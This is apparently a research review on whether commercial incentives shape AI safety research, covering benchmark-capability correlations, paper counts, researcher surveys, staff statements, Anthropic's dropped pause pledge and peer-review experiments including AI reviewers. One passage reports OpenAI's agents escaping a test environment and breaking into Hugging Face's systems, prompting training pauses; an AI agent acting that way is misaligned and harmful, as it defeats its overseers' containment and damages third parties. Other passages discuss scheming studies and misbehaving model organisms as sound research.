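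The scoring rule alone can cause the problem. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. If model A is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If model B is right 90% of the time but always 100% confident, it is overconfident but scores 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. Model B gets the better score because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated 20.1%.

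A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A truthful model is safer in some respects even if scale alone made it truthful, though Ren and colleagues would then have safety researchers work on problems that scale will not solve. The finding also doesn't affect comparisons of two safety methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to abandon this precaution once a benchmark becomes popular. Their figure of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks they included. Two of the most closely correlated, GPQA and QuALITY, are hard question sets that researchers have used to test ways of supervising AI.

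*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper, supports the main point and adds a warning about sample size. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, which act through software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, the model reads a record of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. The headline score on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the rate at which models recognised safe records as safe had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU. The headline score is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results.

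Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues' sample is also small, with 26 chat models, some from the same families. Their very high and very low correlations would probably hold with another set of models, but those near 40%, their cutoff for a low correlation, could easily change.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why other research gets labelled as safety research. Work by a safety team counts as safety research by default, companies want to appear responsible, and academics want grants from funders who care about safety. They did not measure how common any of these is. But a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts will tend to label papers as their authors describe them, so the 8.3% of conference papers classified as safety research must include some whose main result is a more capable model.

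### People, computing power and funders

The best-known account of industry's advantage is a 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which Eastwood summarised for MIT Sloan in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Industry hiring had grown eightfold since 2006, while the number of university research faculty had stayed roughly flat. Industry's models were 29 times larger on average. Companies built the largest models 96% of the time and the leading benchmarks 91% of the time.

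Companies still produce nearly all notable models, with 87 in 2025 to universities' one. Their influence on the literature is less clear. In the papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. But in Stanford HAI's lists of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, the number by industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Part of the difference is that the lists count joint papers with universities separately. The fall could also mean that companies now publish less of their best work.

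*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes earlier work by Klinger and others, which found that AI research, especially research with company involvement, was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods. In a 2022 study, Birhane and colleagues examined the values expressed in highly cited machine-learning papers and found that authors appealed to performance far more often than to social needs or possible harms.

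The field has since converged on one technology. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 34,828 papers that eight conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. The share about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, rose from 2% to 35%. The main contribution was a new algorithm in 47% of the foundation-model papers and an empirical study in 32%. Company influence may have contributed to this convergence, but so may the fact that the models began to work.

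Hao and colleagues also looked at funding. Of the foundation-model papers that named a type of funder, about 85% had government money, 29% corporate money and 10% money from foundations, with some overlap. However, only about 15% of papers gave this information, and those whose funders require an acknowledgement are probably over-represented. In safety research, the largest philanthropic funder by far was Open Philanthropy, which 120 of the 2,328 conference papers credited. These figures don't show whether the money changed what anybody studied. Testing that would require following researchers before and after a grant, alongside similar applicants who were turned down.

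Career moves come closer to such a test. Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 143,000 AI researchers through 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of such studies, they found that researchers who moved from universities to companies later produced less cited, less novel and less disruptive work. A paper is disruptive in this sense if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on.

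Comparisons between teams give a different result. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which papers by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Both results can hold if companies hire researchers who were already doing unusually good work and then assign them to products. Even tracking the same person across jobs does not isolate the effect of the reward, because a new employer also brings different hardware, colleagues and rules about what staff may publish.

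### Other explanations for the same counts

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the companies' focus on work before deployment as evidence that corporate investment has affected what safety researchers study. At least three other causes could explain that focus.

Cost may be one reason companies and universities study different topics. Hao and colleagues found that papers on the initial training of models used significantly more graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, than papers on later stages. The typical accepted paper used only four. Collecting human feedback for an advanced model is also expensive, and companies might dominate that area because they can afford it. Interpretability research does not require the largest models, and Delaney and colleagues point out that it also suits academics because it leads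 to publishable papers. Universities therefore have both financial and career reasons to do a lot of it, and the 657 conference papers cannot show which matters more.

Data can be as scarce as hardware. Developers hold the records of how people use their models, and outsiders see only fragments. This could explain why universities, like developers, publish so little about deployed systems. If so, the two groups publish little for quite different reasons.

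Researchers also differ in what interests them. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to concern about existential risk, which draws attention to the model and away from the products around it. The founders of all three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied named large-scale AI risk as an important motive. Someone who fears catastrophe may join such a company and work on alignment without any bonus. Delaney and colleagues left these values out of their analysis because they could not tell how they would affect the choice between kinds of research.

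The last possibility is that companies do the work and keep it private. By the counts of Strauss and colleagues, it would take little unpublished work to change the comparison. If universities publish everything and companies publish all their safety papers but only 70% of the rest, the true share of safety research at the companies would be about 12%, the same as at the universities. In research on deployed systems, the five companies together would need only about 27 unpublished studies in five years to match the universities' 6%. The companies hold the usage data and have legal reasons not to publish what it shows.

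Researchers outside companies also leave work unpublished. Hao and colleagues asked first authors about the hardware used for 140 papers, and 46% reported more graphics processors than the paper mentioned. Some had run experiments they left out.

Finke's small study, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, shows that such counts can depend heavily on which research they include. Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling steeply at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety studies on a separate website, which Finke's program had not searched. Other readers objected that the companies publish little of their research on making language models more capable, so nobody can work out the true share from public sources.

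The counts are good evidence that there is little public research on deployed systems, but they only weakly support the idea that commercial motives are the reason. A fair test of that idea would be for a developer to change only its bonuses, though outsiders would need its internal project lists to see the result.

### What industry's dominance has done for safety research

Industry's resources have also helped the field. Companies developed human feedback into a practical training method and released PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software that many academics use to build models. Hao and colleagues found that foundation-model researchers used Meta's Llama models more than any others. Anybody can download and retrain these models, which a company's paid service often does not allow.

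Company staff also work with outsiders. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, but the company led only 42. OpenAI staff appear on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. A university group with such a partner may get advice and access that it could not buy. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier research in which joint papers were more likely than others to contain novel and important results.

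The companies' high citation counts also count in their favour, but a few papers account for much of the total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. OpenAI's total in the study was 17,709. Papers like that one attract citations from people who want more useful models as well as people who want safer ones.

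No one can say how much safety research the same people and money would have produced in universities. Academics would have had more freedom to choose their topics, but they could not have studied the newest models unless somebody built them. Hao and colleagues recommend shared, affordable computing for researchers who lack it. This would let more outsiders train and test their own models, but they would still have to get usage records from the developers.

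## What researchers and company staff report

Researchers can explain why they chose a topic, which a count of papers can't show, but their explanations may be wrong. Someone who dropped a long safety project for one that promised a quicker paper may remember only losing interest in the first. Company staff also have salaries, shares and future jobs to think about when they speak in public, so it matters who is speaking and what they risk by speaking.

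### Surveys of researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers, carried out in summer 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those with papers in a public preprint archive, and offered no payment. The response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 4,260, about 4.3% of those invited, gave usable answers. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

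The survey question closest to the theory was how far people agreed that "The technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". A majority agreed. However, people tend to agree with survey statements, and those who agreed with this one may have been thinking of the field in general rather than their own work. Few people raised related concerns when O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 answers, 3.2% mentioned development for profit, 1.6% the speed of development and 0.9% the norms or direction of AI research, compared with 10.6% that were about malicious use.

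Only 3.4% of respondents wrote about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues offer this figure as a corrective to the attention the subject gets from policymakers and the press. The question is a poor measure of how many people fear a catastrophe, because someone who names misinformation as their main worry may fear one too. The answers are also more than two years old.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 authors and asked more directly about safety. For the survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it defined safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond any reduction in risk that comes from making AI more capable. This wording avoids the confusion that Ren and colleagues found in safety benchmarks. The share of researchers who wanted safety research prioritized "more"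 or "much more" was higher than in earlier surveys, though only slightly higher than in 2022. The survey's examples of safety research ranged from interpretability to policy research on the public benefits of AI, so two people who answered "more" may have wanted quite different work.

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) summarizes the results of a survey with a 15% response rate. One reader suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell guessed that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard, but neither critic could measure the effect.

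Survey results on whether to slow AI research seem to conflict. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of the 475 respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the proposals also differ in whom they would affect. A pause in AI research would stop many respondents' own work, while a slowdown at the frontier would affect a few companies.

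Most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey wanted advanced models to be open source, though the survey did not define the term. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) also found support for openness, along with concern that reviewers would be biased against a paper if they knew another conference had rejected it. Neither result shows whether researchers would accept a check for harm before publication. Someone who values openness might welcome such a check if the reviewers published their reasons, or might object to anything that keeps a paper from readers.

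### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, staff of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number soon reached 1,171, and a later copy of the statement lists 1,386.

The signers believe that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They describe each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

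Several signers run the companies or their research. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. People in these jobs help decide how fast their companies move, so they know firsthand whether rivals affect the decision. This makes the statement better evidence of competitive pressure than a survey of academics who have never worked to a release date.

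The statement is also convenient for executives to sign. If competition sets the pace, rivals and governments share the blame for it, and a company that hurried only for revenue could sign too. Junior staff took little risk by signing after their own chief executive or chief scientist, and some may have signed for that reason. The number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the statement and declined.

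The personal comments beside the signatures are more informative because they differ. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that competition would leave very little margin for error. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved. In a comment on the later copy, Ilya Sutskever supported the idea only if countries do it together and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

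None of this shows how much caution companies have given up. A dated account of a developer cutting a safety test short because of a rival's launch would be stronger evidence than another thousand signatures. A promise that carried more personal risk would also be more convincing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that staff at leading American and Chinese developers pledge to walk out together once a set condition is met. Employees who joined would risk their jobs, although the condition protects them from leaving alone.

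In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury gave a similar reason for not slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic once promised more than the signers of the statement asked for, committing in earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace.

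The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this argument. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals continue, and Anthropic now gives that situation as its reason for not making one. Five months later, Amodei and two of the company's other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two positions are consistent, because in both cases they wanted restraint that binds everybody. But until governments or rivals agree to it, Anthropic's own policy is looser than it was.

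The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement on 18 November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They may well disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for a pause in frontier training at a public debate that month. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook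 AGI panel*.

Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about whether the company's presence at the frontier makes other developers more careful or just gives them one more rival to beat. The race model cannot settle this because every team in it has the same preferences, whereas Anthropic's argument depends on the company being more careful than the rest.

Frontier developers sometimes pause on their own despite competition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Axios reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again. Both pauses followed accidents, whereas Anthropic's old commitment was meant to stop development before one happened.

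### Departures and unpublished papers

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike moved to Anthropic and later signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

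In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic. Coxon described the rush to self-improving superintelligence as "gambling with our lives", according to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Coxon said Anthropic is racing to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible developer. Armstrong and colleagues would call this high enmity, which gives a company reason to take more risks even if its staff sincerely care about safety. Anthropic, for its part, argues against pausing alone.

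People who resign in protest have the strongest objections, and a company's critics hear more from them than from satisfied colleagues. But those who stay are not necessarily reassured. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

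In the best-known dispute over a blocked paper, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in 2020 to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's staff. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant research to meet the company's standard. Gebru objected to the process and lost her job, which Google called a resignation and she called a firing. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, passed peer review at an academic conference and was published in 2021, though the reviewers and Google may have applied different standards.

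In a more recent article, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI news site Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish, as they turned research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought this would be harder now. Another former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about its rigour, according to the former employee, who added, "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on." A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about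 its downsides.

This is thin evidence, and the article includes no reply from OpenAI. But the account fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort and reward. It would also help explain why documented cases of blocked papers are rare, since researchers who expect the company to refuse permission would avoid the project and leave no paper to block. Companies have legitimate reasons to hold some work back, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping useful details from criminals. A developer could answer the charge by publishing how many papers its staff submitted for internal review, how many it delayed or refused, and why.

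### The dispute over academic safety research

Universities let researchers publish without going through a communications team, but many people in AI safety prefer to work elsewhere. Some believe that academics who take on slow or unfashionable problems lose grants and jobs to those who publish quickly, as careful labs lost out in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. A milder view is that academic rewards are only loosely related to the value of the work, so a determined researcher can still do something useful while many colleagues don't. The number of safety papers at the main conferences has grown, which fits the milder view better. This growth shows that researchers can publish on safety, but not whether their papers tackle the hardest problems.

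Speed and money also put universities at a disadvantage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take around three months, which is a very long time at the frontier. Journals can take far longer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. By then, AI Impacts had surveyed more researchers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors, and a typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff.

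Safety researchers have built their own training programmes, nonprofits and online forums. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them in 2023 why they did not publish in the usual places. They answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

Critics say that a small group of friends and colleagues ends up checking its own ideas. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not take part in the older field's conferences. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with work on ape language about 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw.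 The group takes the risk of scheming seriously, but points out that most of the alarming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and groups that depend on its money may be slow to question its priorities. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which nevertheless published the criticism.

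The conference counts suggest that the field is becoming less insular, since most of the new safety papers come from people outside its established circle. But the counts include only peer-reviewed papers. They leave out work that appears only on a forum or a company's website, the work critics worry about most.

Research published outside academia can get at least as much scrutiny as peer-reviewed work. Forum readers can reply within hours and at length, while overworked conference reviewers increasingly have chatbots write their reports, so much so that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, has expanded its ethics rules to condemn the practice. How much safety researchers lose by avoiding peer review depends on how often reviewers would have caught their mistakes.

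## Experiments that test how well peer review works

Researchers have tested peer review by sending the same papers to two committees and comparing the decisions, and by planting mistakes in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers found. Since late 2024, large AI conferences have also tried out AI systems that comment on reviews or write them.

### Two committees, one set of papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment that they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

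| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

Committee 1 alone accepted 21 of the 166 papers and Committee 2 alone accepted 22, so they disagreed on 43, or 26%. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers in total (the same number by coincidence), and Committee 2 rejected 21 of those, or 49%. The 26% is a share of all the papers, including the 101 that both committees rejected, while the 49% is a share of only those that Committee 1 accepted. If each committee accepts a share a of the papers and they disagree on a share d, each rejects d/(2a) of the papers the other accepts. Here a and d are both about 26%, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

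Two committees that each accepted this many papers at random would have agreed on about 11 acceptances, and the real committees agreed on 22. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but an accepted paper had roughly even odds of being rejected by different reviewers.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Without the 118 papers that authors withdrew after the first reviews, the disagreement rate would be 26.6%. Decisions had not become noticeably noisier as NeurIPS grew, though the conference now gets more than twice as many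 submissions as it did in 2021.

The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for talks or other special attention, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, respondents considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or flawed method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. These cases matter most for safety because they involve mistakes, not just differences in taste.

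Much of the disagreement at NeurIPS probably did come down to taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer j gives paper i as

y<sub>ij</sub> = f<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

where f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for generosity, then, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Reviewers have to judge novelty and significance, on which sensible people differ. A check on a safety claim would ask a narrower question, so the NeurIPS rates do not carry over to it. Reviewers might agree more often about whether a test supports a conclusion, or less often if few of them knew the subject.

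Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they are right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree and both be wrong. Seven years later, they checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence, and a paper with a false result can still be influential.

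### Mistakes planted in medical manuscripts

Medical journals have tested more directly whether reviewers notice mistakes. For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. About 16% found none and 10% found four or more, according to Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*. Reviewers did no better when the journal hid the authors' names or asked reviewers to sign their reports.

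For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a larger trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Before the second paper, some had attended a training session and others had worked through a self-taught package, but training made only a small difference. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which covers ten trials, reached much the same conclusion. In the one trial that counted errors, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine, and untrained reviewers found 2.7.

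These counts may understate reviewers' ability to find errors, because a reviewer who finds a fatal mistake has little reason to list the rest. In Schroter and colleagues' experiment, the error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, but fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper had, so most of the latter would have let a serious mistake through.

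Journals normally use more than one reviewer, which increases the share of errors found. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 64% of the errors (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower because some errors are hard for everybody to find.

*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another planted-error study, in which 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that a made-up manuscript's results did not support its conclusions. A developer's statement that a model is safe can have the same flaw, with accurate test results and a conclusion that goes beyond them.

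### AI reviewers on planted mistakes

Recent experiments that plant errors in machine-learning papers have mostly tested AI reviewers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an early one from 2023, in which GPT-4 found the mistakes in seven of 13 short computer science papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test with 713 errors, each of which invalidated a key claim in a paper from ICML 2025. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, located 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper and 19.2% when it could name three.

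AI reviewers scored higher within months, though on different tests. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built the AI reviewer for AAAI-26, a large general AI conference, and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). It reads a paper in several stages, checks aspects such as the evaluation and the mathematics separately, and can run code and search the web. It caught 63.9% of 783 planted flaws, compared with 42.9% for a simpler version that used a single prompt.

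In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues compared twelve AI reviewers on 15 machine-learning preprints and 15 from astrophysics. They planted mistakes in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, ranging from a typo to an abstract that contradicted the paper. The best system, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, found 81.1% of the mistakes in the machine-learning papers. Two existing small models trained on real reviews found less than 3%. On unaltered papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

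The instructions also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the mistakes in astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37.3% when given 978 lines of instructions. A statement that "AI has checked" a paper is therefore of little use without the model's name and instructions.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted from one paper the details of its pre-registration (a public study plan made in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. None of the systems' reviews mentioned that some measures might be unreported.

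| Experiment | Reviewers | Mistakes planted | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 people | 8 in one medical paper | 25% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 people | 9 major ones in each of three medical papers | 29–33% on average |
| Xi and colleagues | Five AI models | 713 in machine-learning papers | 39% (best model, ten guesses) |
| Biswas and colleagues | AAAI-26's AI reviewer | 783 in AI papers | 64% |
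| Litvak | Eleven AI systems | 100 in ten psychology papers | 71% (best system) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Eleven AI systems | 180 in 15 machine-learning papers | 81% (best system) |

The table does not show that AI reviewers are better than people, because the two were tested on different mistakes. Software can find a sign change in an equation more easily than a poor choice of patients. AI models also planted many of the mistakes and judged whether the reviews had caught them. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and considered 33 valid (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). Teo, Yamada and colleagues had people read 50 of the contradictions they had planted in AI conference papers, and the readers thought that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026). A poor fit may make a mistake easier to find. But developers have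 released newer models since most of these tests, so the best AI reviewers may now do better than these scores.

Teo and colleagues also found that AI reviewers were more likely to miss a contradiction the further it was from the paper's main claim. This could be a problem for safety evidence, which may depend heavily on details such as how many attempts a model had at a dangerous task.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers on the same papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined score for being correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 got 60.0% and each paper's top-rated human reviewer got 48.2%. But Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine,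 so people who included minor points would have lowered their own scores. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human and often misunderstood the conventions of a specialist field.

Two AI reviewers made similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. An editor who already has one AI review would therefore probably learn more from a person than from another AI model. Combining models can still help. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, while the best one alone caught 71.

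### The missing test on safety claims

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers can recognise a dangerous AI system or a false safety claim. A careful reader could find nearly all the planted mistakes in the manuscript or in a paper it cited. Weak elicitation or an unreported failed test would leave no such mistake in the manuscript. The omissions in Litvak's experiment are the most similar to these problems, and the AI reviewers did worst on them.

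In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags were not random, but most depended on who reviewed the paper.

Testing reviewers on safety claims would require models whose dangers the experimenters already know, such as "model organisms", which are built to misbehave. For each model, the experimenters could write a report that leaves out the tests the model failed and wrongly concludes that it is safe. Some reviewers would get only the report, others would also get the complete test records, and a third group could test the model themselves. The experimenters would count how many false claims each group caught. They would also need to include honest reports on harmless models, since a reviewer who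 objected to everything would catch every false claim.

### AI help for human reviewers

Conferences have turned to AI largely because of the workload. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about twice as many submissions as the year before. The conference tripled its program committee to 28,000 people. Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or junior academics. Verma also cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools when reviewing.

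The strongest evidence on AI help with peer review comes from a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* The AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reports about an hour after submission, but did not review papers itself. It suggested how to make vague comments more specific, pointed to passages in the paper that might answer a reviewer's question, or flagged unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

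The organisers randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews eligible for this feedback. Of the 18,946 reviews that received it, 26.6% changed afterwards, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% figure doesn't apply to everyone who received feedback.

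Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer was in the feedback group. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thakkar and colleagues did not test whether reviewers found more mistakes, and the system was not meant to raise new objections. The trial is good evidence that AI can make reviewers explain their criticisms better, but it does not show that those criticisms were more likely to be correct.

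The AAAI-26 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI-written review alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues report that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. These reviews included no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, 53.9% of those who answered about the AI reviews found them useful and 20.2% did not. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors and dwell on minor points. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught, and 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

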